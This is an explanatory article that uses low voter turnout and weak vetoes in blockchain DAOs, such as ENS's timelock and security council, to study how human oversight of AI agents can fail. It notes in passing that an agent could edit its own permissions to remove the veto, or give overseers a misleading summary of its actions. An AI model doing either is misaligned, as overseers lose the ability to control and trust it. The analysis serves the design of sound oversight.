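# Low turnout in on-chain governance and what it shows about human veto over AI agents

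## How on-chain votes and human vetoes over AI agents work

In on-chain governance, members of an organisation vote publicly on a change, one program counts the votes, and another carries out the change if it passes. These programs, called smart contracts, run on a blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers jointly maintain. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) uses smart contracts to run its rules and treasury, and its members change both by voting. Some DAOs control exchanges and lending services that hold other people's money, so a vote can move those funds or replace the code that protects them.

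An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as spending money or changing software, without a person directing each step. An overseer is a person with the right to block, stop or approve those actions. DAOs have given people comparable powers over software for about a decade, and anyone can look up how often people have used those powers.

Votes in a DAO come from governance tokens, which can be traded and usually carry one vote each. *A Review of DAO Governance* (Han, Lee and Li, 2025) compares these tokens with company shares. In the United States, a shareholder's proposal usually only advises the board, and it has to wait for a shareholder meeting. A DAO has no meetings, so users can submit proposals all year round, and everyone can watch the votes come in. When an on-chain vote ends, a smart contract checks the result and puts it into effect.

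In the standard voting software that OpenZeppelin's *How to set up on-chain governance* explains, a token can't be used to vote until its holder assigns its vote to an address, called a delegate. Holders who want to vote themselves must first name their own address as delegate.

### From forum post to payment

A DAO governs Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which turns blockchain addresses into readable names. In 2026 the DAO decided whether to pay token holders for delegating their voting power to people who actually vote. This was a routine spending decision and fairly typical of DAO governance.

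The security firm Blockful designed the programme and proposed it on the ENS forum in January (Blockful's *[Temp Check] Delegation Incentives Program*). It wanted a 90-day pilot with up to 90,000 ENS, the DAO's governance token, in rewards and a cap on how much each address could collect. Nick Johnson, a co-founder of ENS, objected that caps would push large holders to spread their tokens over many addresses, which would distort the data on who holds what. Blockful kept the caps for the pilot but agreed to publish a script that anyone could use to reproduce the payouts, and to commit in advance to a source of random numbers for a lottery among small holders.

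The plan then went to a vote on Snapshot, a site where token holders vote for free by signing messages. Such a vote is off-chain, so no contract acts on the result, but members treat it as binding. ENS's *Process of submitting a Proposal* also provides for a written draft at this stage, and a contributor checks the draft's form before scheduling the vote. Members approved the programme but still had to settle its funding.

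On 29 June 2026 the funding request went on-chain. In the OpenZeppelin design, an on-chain proposal contains a plain-language description and a list of actions, each with a target address, an encoded function call and an amount of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Only the actions run. In this proposal, they were to transfer 90,000 ENS and 5 ether from the treasury to the DAO stewards' multisig, an account that pays out only when several of them sign.

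Delegates had about a week to vote for or against the proposal, or abstain. The voting page, Tally's *[6.47][Executable] Delegation Incentives Program (Funding Transfer)* (2026), shows 1.34 million votes for, 2.57 votes against and no abstentions. The proposal had to win a majority and reach quorum, the minimum number of votes needed to be valid. According to the forum's *Voting Period Bulletin*, the ENS quorum is one million votes, and only votes for and abstentions count towards it.

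Voting closed on 6 July, and about six hours later someone queued the proposal in the timelock, which sets a minimum delay between the approval of an action and its execution. The ENS timelock's minimum is two days. The proposal was executed on 15 July, nine days after it was queued.

Execution is not fully automatic, because someone has to send the transaction that triggers it. The exchange Uniswap has a DAO that follows much the same sequence, and its *Governance Process* lets anyone send the transaction once the timelock has expired. The sender cannot change its content. In the OpenZeppelin software, a proposal's identifier is a hash of its contents, a kind of fingerprint, so an altered version would not match the one that passed.

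### Who can stop a proposal

A proposal is easiest to stop early. The proposer can drop it, the contributor can decline to schedule a draft that doesn't follow the required format, and a majority can vote it down on Snapshot. To go on-chain, it needs a backer whose address has at least 100,000 ENS delegated to it. These defences are weak against an attacker because the forum stage, which ENS calls the temperature check, is optional, and a person with enough delegated votes can submit a proposal directly to the contract.

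Once voting has begun, opponents can vote against the proposal. It also fails if turnout falls short of quorum, however lopsided the count. Some DAOs also allow cancellation at this stage, under rules that vary with the software. Tally's *Canceling Proposals* describes two older designs in which anyone can cancel a proposal if the proposer's voting power falls below the threshold for submitting one. OpenZeppelin leaves the rules to each DAO's developers and offers them an optional "proposal guardian" who can cancel at any point.

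After the vote, absence favours the proposal, because a queued proposal needs no further support and goes ahead unless somebody cancels it. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, point out that a timelock alone does not prevent an unsafe action. The delay helps only if someone spots the problem and someone has the authority to cancel.

In ENS, that authority belongs to a Security Council of eight members, which ENS (2026) describes as an emergency brake. This is a standing council, a small named group, often paid and on call, that can cancel or pause actions. While the delegation money sat in the timelock, four of the eight members could have cancelled the transfer; the council that took over later in July needs five. Members can only cancel a queued proposal, not edit it or redirect the funds. ENS's *Security Council* limits cancellation to cases such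 as a breach of the ENS constitution or a proposal that serves only an attacker, so a delegate who thought the programme a waste of money had no remedy left after 6 July.

Nobody can veto an action that has already run. In September 2021, voters at the lending service Compound approved an upgrade with a bug that made the contract hand out tokens by mistake. The fix had to go through the same voting process as the upgrade. Madhwal and colleagues use the case to show that the power to pause a system does not include the power to undo what it has done.

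### Four forms of oversight

AI agents can already spend money on blockchains. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) sorts these systems by how they connect to the chain. Some agents only read data, some prepare transactions, and some sign transactions on their own. Algithami warns that a compromised agent could drain a wallet before a person could intervene, and the payments would be final.

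The four main ways to give overseers a say differ most in what happens when no overseer acts. For example, a charity might have five trustees and an AI agent that manages its events budget.

Under an *approval requirement*, an action happens only if enough overseers approve it. For example, the charity's agent wants to book a hall for €4,000, and the bank releases the money once three trustees have agreed. If they ignore the message, the hall isn't booked. Under an *objection window*, an action happens unless enough overseers object before a deadline. For example, the agent lists the week's payments on Monday, and they go out on Thursday unless two trustees object. If nobody opens the list, all the payments go out.

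Under a *renewal requirement*, an agent's authority lapses unless overseers renew it at set intervals. For example, the agent's payment card might stop working on the first day of each quarter until the trustees vote to extend it. Between renewals, the agent can spend without approval for each payment. An *emergency stop* lets one or a few named people halt a system at once. For example, a treasurer who sees twelve orders for the same sound system could freeze the account from a phone, but the orders would stand if the treasurer were on holiday and missed them.

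ENS has used all four. Its on-chain vote is an approval requirement, and its timelock and council together create an objection window, but only eight people may object. The outgoing council also held an emergency stop, a separate power to disable a compromised contract that handles name registrations.

The council's power to cancel was due to lapse on 24 July 2026 unless the DAO renewed it. The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council* reports that the first renewal passed off-chain but failed on-chain after Johnson voted against it, saying that the council should continue with different members. The DAO then elected a new council and approved its powers a few days before the deadline. Renewal requirements usually guard against neglect, but the person who blocked this renewal was paying close attention. Even after the deadline, the power ends only when someone calls the contract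 function that removes it.

### The links of a working veto

A veto stops a bad action only if six conditions hold. The action must be visible, someone must look at it, and that person must understand it. Then enough overseers must act, they must act in time, and the block must be one that nobody can switch off. Even if each condition holds 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones held, the veto works only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

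A DAO's on-chain proposals, votes and queued actions are public, but people can see an AI agent's actions only to the extent that its builders log them and show someone the log.

A proposal can be open to inspection without anyone inspecting it, but someone did check the ENS proposal. The forum thread accompanying the vote, also titled *[6.47][Executable] Delegation Incentives Program (Funding Transfer)*, contains a report that a simulation of the live proposal moved the stated sums to the stated account, along with commands for repeating the test. The test code came from Blockful, the firm behind the programme, so this was a real check but not an outside audit.

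Understanding a proposal is harder, because its description and code can differ. In 2023 an attacker submitted a proposal to the DAO of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of payments. According to ENS, the proposal's contract looked legitimate during review but changed its behaviour after the vote, which gave the attacker control of the DAO. Uniswap's voting pages now simulate a proposal's effects before anyone posts it, which helps, but a simulation may miss code that changes later. An overseer who reads only an AI agent's own summary of a payment is in much the same position as a delegate who reads only a proposal's description.

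The number of overseers who must act is a compromise between preventing abuse and making sure enough of them can be reached. When ENS raised its council's threshold from four signatures to five, it made the power harder to abuse, but four unreachable members can now prevent a cancellation, where it used to take five. Someone must also find the problem, reach the members and collect their signatures within two days, and some systems have allowed far less time. In 2022 an attacker took over a vote at Beanstalk, a stablecoin project, by borrowing tokens, using them to approve and execute the theft, and repaying them, all within a single transaction.

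A veto fails if the system it constrains can change the controls. Madhwal and colleagues note that an approved upgrade may alter administrative permissions or the governance system itself, so a malicious proposal could remove the council meant to stop it. An AI agent that can edit its own permissions could likewise remove the human veto over it. A veto that nobody can override is also dangerous. When planning its first council, ENS observed that an attacker who captured the whole multisig could cancel every transaction, including any that would remove the attacker. An expiry date on the veto power would at least end the attacker's ability to do this.

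### The comparison under test

The parts of a DAO vote correspond to the parts of a supervised AI agent roughly as follows.

| In a DAO | With an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Token holder or delegate | Overseer |
| Proposal | Action the agent plans to take |
| Plain-language description | Agent's summary of the action |
| Quorum | Minimum number of overseers who must respond |
| Timelock | Review period before the action takes effect |
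| Cancellation by a council | Veto |

Turnout, the share of possible votes that people cast, is low in most DAOs, even though token holders have money at stake, can see every proposal, and can vote on it or choose a delegate who will. The inference under test is that a veto over an AI agent may also fail if it depends on people who check in only occasionally. This is an argument by analogy, so its strength depends on how similar the two groups are, and in particular on whether overseers of AI agents would neglect their powers for the same reasons that token holders do.

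## Who votes in DAOs, and how few can decide

In October 2026, Madhwal and colleagues measured voting in 54 DAOs. On a typical recent proposal in the median DAO, voters cast 4.3% of the governance tokens in existence. The number of addresses that voted was 3.2% of the number of registered delegates. The largest delegate held a median of 42% of the delegated votes, and the ten largest together held 98%.

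Turnout was lower in the June 2026 vote on the ENS delegation programme. The 1.34 million votes for the programme were about 1.3% of the supply of 100 million ENS tokens.

To build their sample, Madhwal and colleagues started with all 7,864 organisations on Tally, the site that hosted the ENS vote. More than half had no recorded proposal. The researchers cut the remaining 3,234 to 636 by removing test projects, tokens on practice networks, one-of-a-kind tokens and duplicates. Only 80 of those had a token that matched a price record at CryptoCompare, a market-data company, and further checks on the matches left 54.

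The sample therefore includes only DAOs whose tokens have a market price, which are probably better known than those excluded. It also leaves out any DAO that votes only on Snapshot. Only 25 of the 54 had completed a vote in the previous year, so the medians partly describe organisations that have become inactive.

DAOs that closed down are less likely to appear in samples. In *The rise and fall of DAOstack*, Davó (2025) traced all 92 DAOs on DAOstack, an early platform that stopped operating in 2023, and found that most were small and short-lived. In a 60-day trial that the crypto project Kyber Network ran there with about 5,000 members, few people voted and many proposals failed to win a majority. The platform stalled because its users became inactive, not because it had too few of them. Samples of surviving DAOs may therefore overstate turnout, though nobody has measured by how much.

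### One vote, six turnout figures

Turnout figures are hard to compare because researchers divide by different things. Madhwal and colleagues divide by the total supply of tokens:

turnout = average votes cast per proposal ÷ total token supply

The average covers up to 20 of the most recent completed proposals. For concentration, they use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a standard measure of how far a few firms dominate a market. It takes the share of delegated votes that each of the 100 largest delegates holds, squares the shares and adds them up:

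HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s₁₀₀²

The index is 1 if one delegate holds everything and 0.01 if a hundred delegates hold equal shares. To connect voting power with quorum, they also define the effective quorum coalition, which is the smallest number of the largest delegates whose combined votes reach quorum. If w₁ is the number of votes the largest delegate holds, w₂ the number the next largest holds, and q the quorum, then:

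effective quorum coalition = the smallest k for which w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ ≥ q

For example, a hypothetical DAO that owns a solar farm has issued 10 million tokens. Its founders can't yet use 4 million of them, so 6 million are in circulation. Some of its 4,000 holders have delegated 2 million tokens to 205 addresses. The five largest delegates have 800,000, 400,000, 300,000, 200,000 and 100,000 votes, and the other 200 have 1,000 each. The quorum is 400,000 votes.

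The DAO votes on hiring a new maintenance firm. The delegates with 300,000 and 100,000 votes take part, along with 20 of the small delegates. Together, these 22 delegates cast 420,000 votes. They all own tokens, and they represent 1,000 holders, including themselves.

| What the figure measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Votes cast, as a share of total supply | 420,000 ÷ 10,000,000 | 4.2% |
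| Votes cast, as a share of circulating supply | 420,000 ÷ 6,000,000 | 7% |
| Votes cast, as a share of delegated votes | 420,000 ÷ 2,000,000 | 21% |
| Delegates who voted, as a share of all delegates | 22 ÷ 205 | 10.7% |
| Holders who voted themselves, as a share of all holders | 22 ÷ 4,000 | 0.6% |
| Holders whose delegate voted, as a share of all holders | 1,000 ÷ 4,000 | 25% |

A critic of the solar farm could truthfully report turnout of 0.6%, and a supporter 25%. The figure comparable to the 4.3% median is 4.2%, although the study would average it over several proposals. The 4.2% figure understates the share of usable votes that people cast, because its denominator includes the founders' locked tokens.

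The five largest delegates hold 40%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the delegated votes, so the HHI is 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.0025, or 0.235, and the small delegates add almost nothing to it. The median HHI in the real sample is 0.252. The effective quorum coalition is one, because the largest delegate's 800,000 votes are twice the quorum. With a quorum of 1 million it would be two, and with a quorum of 2.5 million no coalition would be large enough.

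Madhwal and colleagues could calculate this number for 38 of their 54 DAOs. In 24 of the 38, the largest delegate alone could reach quorum. The same was true of 14 of the 23 recently active DAOs with usable data, so dormant DAOs don't explain the result.

A quorum exists to stop a handful of people from deciding for everyone, but in those 24 DAOs a single address can meet it. That address can still lose if others vote the other way. In the solar farm case, the largest delegate didn't take part. But if a DAO decides by simple majority, one large vote in favour is enough when nobody else votes.

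Another 11 DAOs had the opposite problem, a quorum larger than all the votes that holders had delegated. No proposal can pass until holders delegate more tokens or the quorum comes down, which blocks repairs as well as harmful proposals. The remaining five DAOs had missing or unusable data.

Large DAOs often set their quorums close to the median DAO's turnout. According to *Blockchain Governance* (2024), the quorum is 4% of the voting supply at Uniswap and Compound and 5% at Lido, a service for earning rewards on ether. Aave, a lending service, has one threshold at 2% and another at 20%. A DAO with a 4% quorum and 4.3% turnout needs nearly all of its regular voters to take part, so a vote can fail if one large delegate is absent.

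### Earlier counts

DAO turnout was already low by early 2022. Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance*, examined 84 proposals at Compound and 10 at Uniswap, using data up to March 2022. On average, people voted with less than 10% of the total token supply, or about 15% of the tokens in circulation. Participation at US shareholder meetings is about 70%. By March 2022, Compound had 188,198 token holders and 1,766 delegates, and about 20 delegates were voting on a typical proposal.

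More addresses have voted since. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) collected the full on-chain records of five DAOs up to June 2025. Its totals imply averages of about 43 votes per proposal at Compound and about 640 at Uniswap. Both are still tiny compared with the number of holders, and one person may control several addresses.

*The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2023) compared 21 DAOs. In 17 of them, fewer than ten delegates together held more than half of the voting power, and in 12, three or fewer did. Three DAOs appear in all of these studies, so their figures can be compared.

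| Delegates needed for a majority of delegated votes | March 2022 (Fritsch and colleagues) | January 2023 (Feichtinger and colleagues) | June 2025 (Messias and Ide) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound | 8 | 6 | 13 |
| Uniswap | 11 | 11 | 16 |
| ENS | 18 | 19 | 1 |

Compound and Uniswap have become a little less concentrated. The fall at ENS is so steep that differences in what each team counted may partly explain it. Feichtinger and colleagues left out accounts that belong to smart contracts because nobody could vote with the tokens in them. One such account held 61% of all ENS tokens under a time lock.

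Across the 2026 sample of DAOs, the median number of delegates needed for a majority was two. Voting power is thus more dispersed in Uniswap and Compound than in the typical DAO, and their figures make DAO voting in general look broader than it is.

*The Illusion of Democracy* (Liu, 2025, *University of Pennsylvania Journal of Business Law*) reviewed more than 4,963 voting events and concluded that DAOs are inherently susceptible to low participation. "Inherently" may be too strong, because *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) reports that the average vote drew about 64% of voting power among DAOs on the Internet Computer, a blockchain with its own governance system.

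That percentage uses yet another denominator, the voting power in "neurons", which are accounts where holders have locked up tokens to vote. People who never locked any up don't lower the figure. A neuron can also copy another neuron's votes automatically, so high turnout in this system doesn't mean that many people looked at the proposal.

### What the voters decide

When people do vote, they mostly agree. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026) analysed 127,281 proposals and about 51 million votes on Snapshot between October 2020 and November 2023. On average, options that approved a proposal received about 80% of the voting power. On-chain votes are at least as lopsided. The paper cites earlier research in which the median Compound proposal won 97.7% of the vote.

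Balietti and colleagues estimated how an option's share of the voting power varied with its place on the ballot, whether it approved the proposal, and whether the proposal's author had voted for it. Holding the other features constant in each case, they found that an option the author voted for received 58.8 percentage points more of the voting power than one the author did not choose. An option that approved the proposal received 27.1 points more than one that did not, and an option listed first received 7.7 points more than one listed second.

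Proposals with very few votes inflate the author's advantage. Dropping those with fewer than two votes removed about a quarter of the options in the main sample and reduced the advantage to 39.7 points. In the largest financial DAOs, where more people take part and more money is at stake, the advantage was still large, at 27 to 33 points.

Part of the advantage comes from proposal authors voting with their own tokens. On proposals where both the author and other people voted, Balietti and colleagues found an advantage of 45.6 points, which dropped to 29.7 when they removed the author's own votes. So about two-thirds of the advantage came from other voters.

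The proposal's author cast the first vote in 54% of proposals with at least ten voters, so authors usually weren't joining a side that was already winning. Snapshot normally displays the author's identity and the running count, so later voters could see which option the author preferred.

Voters who haven't studied a proposal may side with its author out of trust, or they may follow the early votes. Authors may also have asked around beforehand and dropped ideas that were going to lose. The data are observational and can't separate these explanations, but the author's advantage is smaller in DAOs where voters have more reason to inform themselves, which fits the idea that voters trust the author instead of studying the proposal. The researchers warn against reading a lopsided result as broad agreement.

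An AI agent that submits its plans for review is in the same position as a DAO proposal's author. If its overseers behave like Snapshot voters, their unanimous approval may show only that they trusted the agent.

Some proposal authors also have enough votes to decide the outcome themselves. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a review of DAO research, cites an analysis of the voting power of project owners, developers and other insiders in 872 DAOs. In 7.5% of the DAOs, the insiders had enough voting power on average to decide votes alone.

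Large delegates seldom need to use their power to outvote everyone else. Fritsch and colleagues compared the biggest delegates, who together held 90% of the voting rights, with the rest. The two groups disagreed on only 6 of Compound's 84 proposals and 1 of Uniswap's 10. One large Compound delegate could have changed the outcome of five of the nine proposals it voted on by switching sides, but delegates' votes actually decided the result much less often.

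### Whether important decisions draw more voters

Low turnout on routine matters would be harmless if people voted on the important ones. Similarly, an overseer who ignores a hundred small payments but checks the suspicious one is doing the job well.

Feichtinger and colleagues found that participation varied from one proposal to the next and concluded that interest depends on the content. According to *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* (2024), two Compound proposals drew 579 and 404 voters, compared with a typical turnout of about 20 in early 2022. But more voters don't necessarily bring much more voting power. For half of the 133 Compound proposals in that study, the votes of two voters would have been enough to pass the proposal.

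Indexed Finance, a DAO that ran investment funds, is the clearest case of people returning in time. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) recounts how a proposal nearly took money from its treasury because so few members were voting. A prominent member raised the alarm, and many people voted against the proposal at the last minute. These members were willing to act once they knew, but they needed someone who was already watching to tell them.

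*Democracy for DAOs*, however, found that participation on the Internet Computer was typically lower for critical proposals than for other kinds. This finding directly compares more and less important decisions, but it covers one unusual system.

Comparing whole DAOs doesn't show an effect of money either. Madhwal and colleagues found almost no relationship between turnout and the market value of a DAO's tokens (a rank correlation of 0.06, on a scale from −1 to 1). With only 27 DAOs, they could reliably have detected only a strong relationship, about 0.5 or more, so a moderate one may exist. DAOs with more valuable tokens did have more holders and delegates, but the holders didn't vote with a larger share of the supply.

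*Open Problems in DAOs* (2023) lists what causes turnout among its unanswered research questions. Until researchers answer it, a designer has no good reason to assume that absent overseers will show up when the stakes are high.

### What delegation repairs and what it concentrates

Delegation is the usual remedy for low turnout. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, notes that delegation lets people take part without following every proposal and saves them transaction fees. Aave makes it optional, while Compound, ENS and Uniswap require it.

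ENS is the best example of delegation working. When it first distributed its tokens, people had to name a delegate to claim them. Feichtinger and colleagues found that about 60% of ENS holders were represented in an average vote, either because they voted or because their delegate did. That is remarkably high for a DAO, and ENS only asked holders to make one choice, when it already had their attention. But the same rule also created many delegates who never voted.

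At Uniswap and Compound, most delegations were made by holders to activate their own votes, not to appoint a representative. In the records that Messias and Ide collected, 92% of delegations at Uniswap and 83% at Compound went from an address to itself, compared with 29% at ENS. The contrast is similar when measured by voting power. Feichtinger and colleagues classed a delegate as a "community delegate" if no single holder supplied more than half of its votes. These delegates controlled about half of the votes at ENS but around 10% or less at Compound and Uniswap.

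Whether delegation concentrates power depends on what would otherwise have happened to the votes. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) treats everyone who doesn't vote as a single bloc, which it calls the "inactivity whale", after the slang for a very large holder. Delegating some of this bloc's tokens to active voters breaks it up, and the paper proves that this makes a DAO more decentralised by its measure as long as no delegate becomes too big.

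In the solar-farm DAO, 4 million of the 6 million circulating tokens have no delegate, so the largest bloc is the inactive one, with two-thirds of the total. If holders delegated 100,000 of those tokens to each of ten new delegates, the inactive bloc would shrink to half. If they delegated all 4 million to the delegate who already has 800,000, a single address would control 80% of the total.

Non-voters in an objection window can reasonably be treated as a bloc, even though they have never agreed on anything, because everyone who stays silent has the same effect on the outcome.

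Votes tend to go to delegates who already have many. The most popular ENS delegate had 6,614 supporters. Messias and Ide partly blame the design of delegation pages. Tally lets users sort delegates by voting power, by number of supporters or at random, but gives them little help finding one who shares their views. The researchers didn't test a different page, and infer the effect of the ranking from studies of online shopping and similar settings. They also cite Fang and colleagues, who found that people become more engaged once others delegate to them, but tend to side with the majority.

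Token holders also seem to consider a delegate's track record, at least when they first choose one. In *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance*, Bongaerts, Lambert and colleagues (2025) followed every address that ranked among the top five voters in any Uniswap vote between September 2020 and April 2022. Addresses that had made proposals received about 59 times as many votes from others as those that hadn't, and successful proposals accounted for most of the effect.

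But the same study shows why a count of delegates can mislead. Delegates with ties to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in Uniswap, received far more delegated votes than other delegates. In eleven on-chain votes the firm took part in, its affiliates voted against it once. Bongaerts and colleagues suspect that the firm used delegation to make its control look more dispersed than it was. Similarly, a panel of six overseers offers little more protection than a single overseer if five of them always vote with the sixth.

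Token holders who delegate their votes can also neglect to review their choice. Choosing a delegate takes a minute, but a good delegate may later lose interest or change course. At Uniswap, a delegation stays in place until the holder signs a new transaction and pays a fee.

Few people who delegate their votes seem to revisit the decision. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) covers Cardano, a blockchain whose token holders assign their votes to representatives. Between September 2024 and August 2025, 220,784 holders delegated to 1,373 representatives, and 94% of the holders never changed their choice, even when a representative had become inactive. The ten largest representatives held 48.7% of the active voting power.

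The 94% figure needs careful interpretation. Cardano's system was new, and people who delegated near the end of the eleven months had little time to reconsider. Others may have been happy with their choice. The holders whose representatives had stopped voting are more worrying, because their votes no longer had any effect and they could have seen this in the public record.

Large delegates can also fail to vote. In 2022, Uniswap's second-largest delegate held almost 12.8 million votes, all from one address, and had never voted, according to Fritsch and colleagues. In *Is DAO Governance Fostering Democracy?*, Peña-Calvin, Duenas-Cid and Ahmed found a similar pattern at Decentraland, a virtual world that its users govern, where a few members held much of the voting power and didn't use it. In such cases, delegation moves the attention problem from thousands of holders to a few delegates, which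 makes it easier to find out who isn't paying attention but means that one absence does more damage.

### Silence as consent

None of these figures show why people didn't vote, because the blockchain records nothing when someone doesn't vote. A non-voter may have read the proposal, liked it and seen that it was going to pass, or may not have known there was a vote.

Several findings fit the more charitable reading, in which someone could follow a DAO closely for years and have no reason to vote. Most proposals have already been through a forum discussion and a trial vote, so the bad ideas may be gone before the formal vote. Small delegates rarely disagree with large ones. And once a proposal has 97% support, another vote in favour takes time, and possibly a transaction fee, without changing the result.

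Consent doesn't explain other findings well. A Cardano holder whose representative has stopped voting hasn't agreed to anything by leaving the delegation in place. The tendency to vote with the author also suggests that some voters rely on someone else's judgement, and those who stay away are probably no better informed.

Low turnout doesn't always reflect consent or neglect. Feichtinger and colleagues found that almost 30% of the votes cast at ENS on an average day came from addresses with no voting power. They suspect that many of these voters didn't realise they first had to delegate their tokens to themselves. They had made a choice, but a count of tokens would record them as absent.

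The ambiguity matters most under an objection window, which works only if most people who stay silent would have agreed. Turnout alone can't show whether they would have.

A better test is a proposal that holders would certainly oppose if they understood it. At Indexed Finance, members seemed to consent by staying silent while a proposal threatened their own treasury, but many voted against it as soon as someone warned them.

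## Why people with a veto stop watching

Economists and psychologists have four explanations for why people like the members of Indexed Finance neglect votes that matter to them. One vote may be too small to change the result. Each person in a group may leave the work to the others. Checking may seem pointless when it never turns anything up. And people are bad at spotting rare things, even when looking for them. These explanations call for different remedies, and paying overseers helps with only some of the problems.

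### One vote among many

The standard model of why people don't vote goes back to the economist Anthony Downs, who weighed the costs of voting against its benefits in 1957. In this model, a person votes only if

p × B > C

Here p is the chance that this vote decides the outcome, B is what the voter gains from the better outcome, and C is the time and effort it takes to read the proposal and vote. Not voting because p × B is too small is called rational abstention.

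Suppose a harmful proposal would cut the price of a DAO's token by 10%. A holder with $2,000 of tokens would lose $200. If reading the proposal and voting takes $20 worth of time, the effort is worthwhile only if the vote has more than a 10% chance of deciding the result. A holder with $2 million of tokens would lose $200,000, so the threshold falls to 0.01%, and such a large vote is also far more likely to be decisive.

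Large holders should therefore vote more often than small ones. Fritsch and colleagues found this pattern among delegates at Compound and Uniswap. At Compound, four of the largest delegates had most of the power to reverse a result by switching sides. Most of the small delegates' power to do so came from two very close votes, one in each DAO. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* (Han, Lee and Li, 2026) builds the same imbalance into its theory of DAOs, in which a large holder can swing a vote but a small holder can't do so alone.

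The model does not easily explain why the large Uniswap delegate never voted, or why hundreds of small voters there vote with no realistic hope of deciding anything. Economists often account for the small voters by adding a term D for a sense of duty, so that a person votes if p × B + D > C. This makes the model more realistic but harder to refute, because some value of D will fit almost any turnout.

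Rational abstention also matters much less in a small group. Suppose two of the charity's five trustees must object to stop a payment. If each of the other four has a 30% chance of objecting to a bad payment, exactly one of them will object about 41% of the time, and the fifth trustee's objection is then enough to stop it. Trustees who ignore their messages therefore can't easily claim that their votes make no difference.

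### Waiting for someone else

In 1985, the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a different problem, the volunteer's dilemma. Several people see that something is wrong, and any one of them can fix it. Each person who acts gives up c, and everyone receives a benefit b, larger than c, if at least one person acts.

Let q be the chance that a given watcher does nothing. A watcher who acts ends up with b − c. One who waits gets b unless all n − 1 others also do nothing, which is worth b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹) on average. If everyone follows the same strategy, the two must be equal in equilibrium, so

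qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b

and the chance that nobody acts is

qⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

With a cost equal to a tenth of the benefit, the results are as follows.

| Watchers | Chance that a given watcher acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts approaches c/b, or 10%. A person watching alone would always act, because the benefit exceeds the cost. So in this model, each extra watcher makes the group less reliable. Lowering the cost of acting makes a group of any size more reliable. If c/b falls to 0.01, the chance that nobody acts never rises above 1%.

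The game also has equilibria in which one particular person acts and the others rely on that person. These equilibria never fail, but people need some way of knowing whose turn it is, such as a duty rota. The model leaves out the chance that the person on duty is ill or asleep.

It also assumes that one volunteer is enough. That can be true of raising the alarm, as a single member did at Indexed Finance, but cancelling a proposal at ENS now takes five signatures.

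The voting model and the volunteer's dilemma both start with a harmful proposal and describe only who will deal with it. Neither includes an opponent who reacts to the people watching.

### Checking work that is usually honest

In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone knows that something is wrong, but overseers usually have to check to find out. Checking is worthwhile only if bad actions are common enough, and how common they are may depend on how often people check. Game theorists study this two-way dependence in the inspection game, and blockchain researchers call the resulting problem the verifier's dilemma.

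Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, analyse a two-player version set in an optimistic rollup, a system that processes transactions away from the main blockchain and accepts each result unless someone challenges it. An asserter states a result, which may be false, and a checker can pay C to check it. If the checker catches a false result, the checker receives the asserter's deposit R. If a false result is accepted, the asserter gains U and the checker loses L.

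| | Claim is false | Claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Checker checks | Checker gains R − C, asserter loses R | Checker loses C, asserter gets 0 |
| Checker doesn't check | Checker loses L, asserter gains U | Both get 0 |

If the checker always checks, the asserter has no reason to lie, so checking is a waste of money. But the asserter will always lie if the checker never checks, which makes checking worth the money. As long as C is less than R + L, the only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each player chooses at random and neither can gain by changing strategy.

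Let π be the chance that a claim is false and α the chance that the checker checks it. The checker does equally well either way when

π(R − C) − (1 − π)C = −πL, so π = C/(R + L)

The asserter does equally well by lying or telling the truth when

(1 − α)U − αR = 0, so α = U/(R + U)

A false claim gets through with probability π(1 − α). In the following examples, a successful lie earns the asserter $900 and costs the checker $100.

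| Asserter's deposit (R) | Cost of checking (C) | Claims that are false | Claims checked | Claims that are false and get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10 | 5% | 90% | 0.5% |
| $300 | $10 | 2.5% | 75% | 0.63% |
| $900 | $10 | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| $100 | $5 | 2.5% | 90% | 0.25% |

Raising the deposit from $100 to $900 makes lies five times rarer, but it also reduces checking from 90% to 50%, so just as many lies get through. A smaller risk of being caught is enough to deter an asserter who has more to lose, and the checker has less reason to look when there are fewer lies to find. At $300, slightly more lies get through than at $100 or $900. Mamageishvili and Felten show that the rate of undetected lies peaks when the deposit, R, equals √(UL), so only deposits well above that level make the system safer.

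Halving the cost of checking halves the number of lies but doesn't change how often checkers check. That rate depends only on what the asserter stands to gain or lose, and the number of lies depends on what the checker stands to gain or lose. Penalizing checkers more heavily for missing a lie therefore also makes lies rarer without making checkers check more often.

Other blockchain models give similar results. *opML* (2024) describes how to run machine-learning models off-chain and have validators check the results and challenge them. It derives the same formula, C/(R + L), for how often someone submits a false result. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) also finds the dilemma in a more detailed model, where validators with little or no deposit at risk would rather check at random and accept the penalty than pay to search properly.

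Adding checkers doesn't solve the problem. Mamageishvili and Felten work through a case in which $1 billion could be stolen, the asserter deposits $1 million, each validator deposits $100,000 and checking a claim costs $1. A single validator checks 99.9% of claims. With twelve validators, each checks about 44%, and the chance that nobody checks is still about 0.1%. False claims become nearly six times as common, because each validator expects to share any reward. They recommend having as few validators as possible, while allowing for some that go offline.

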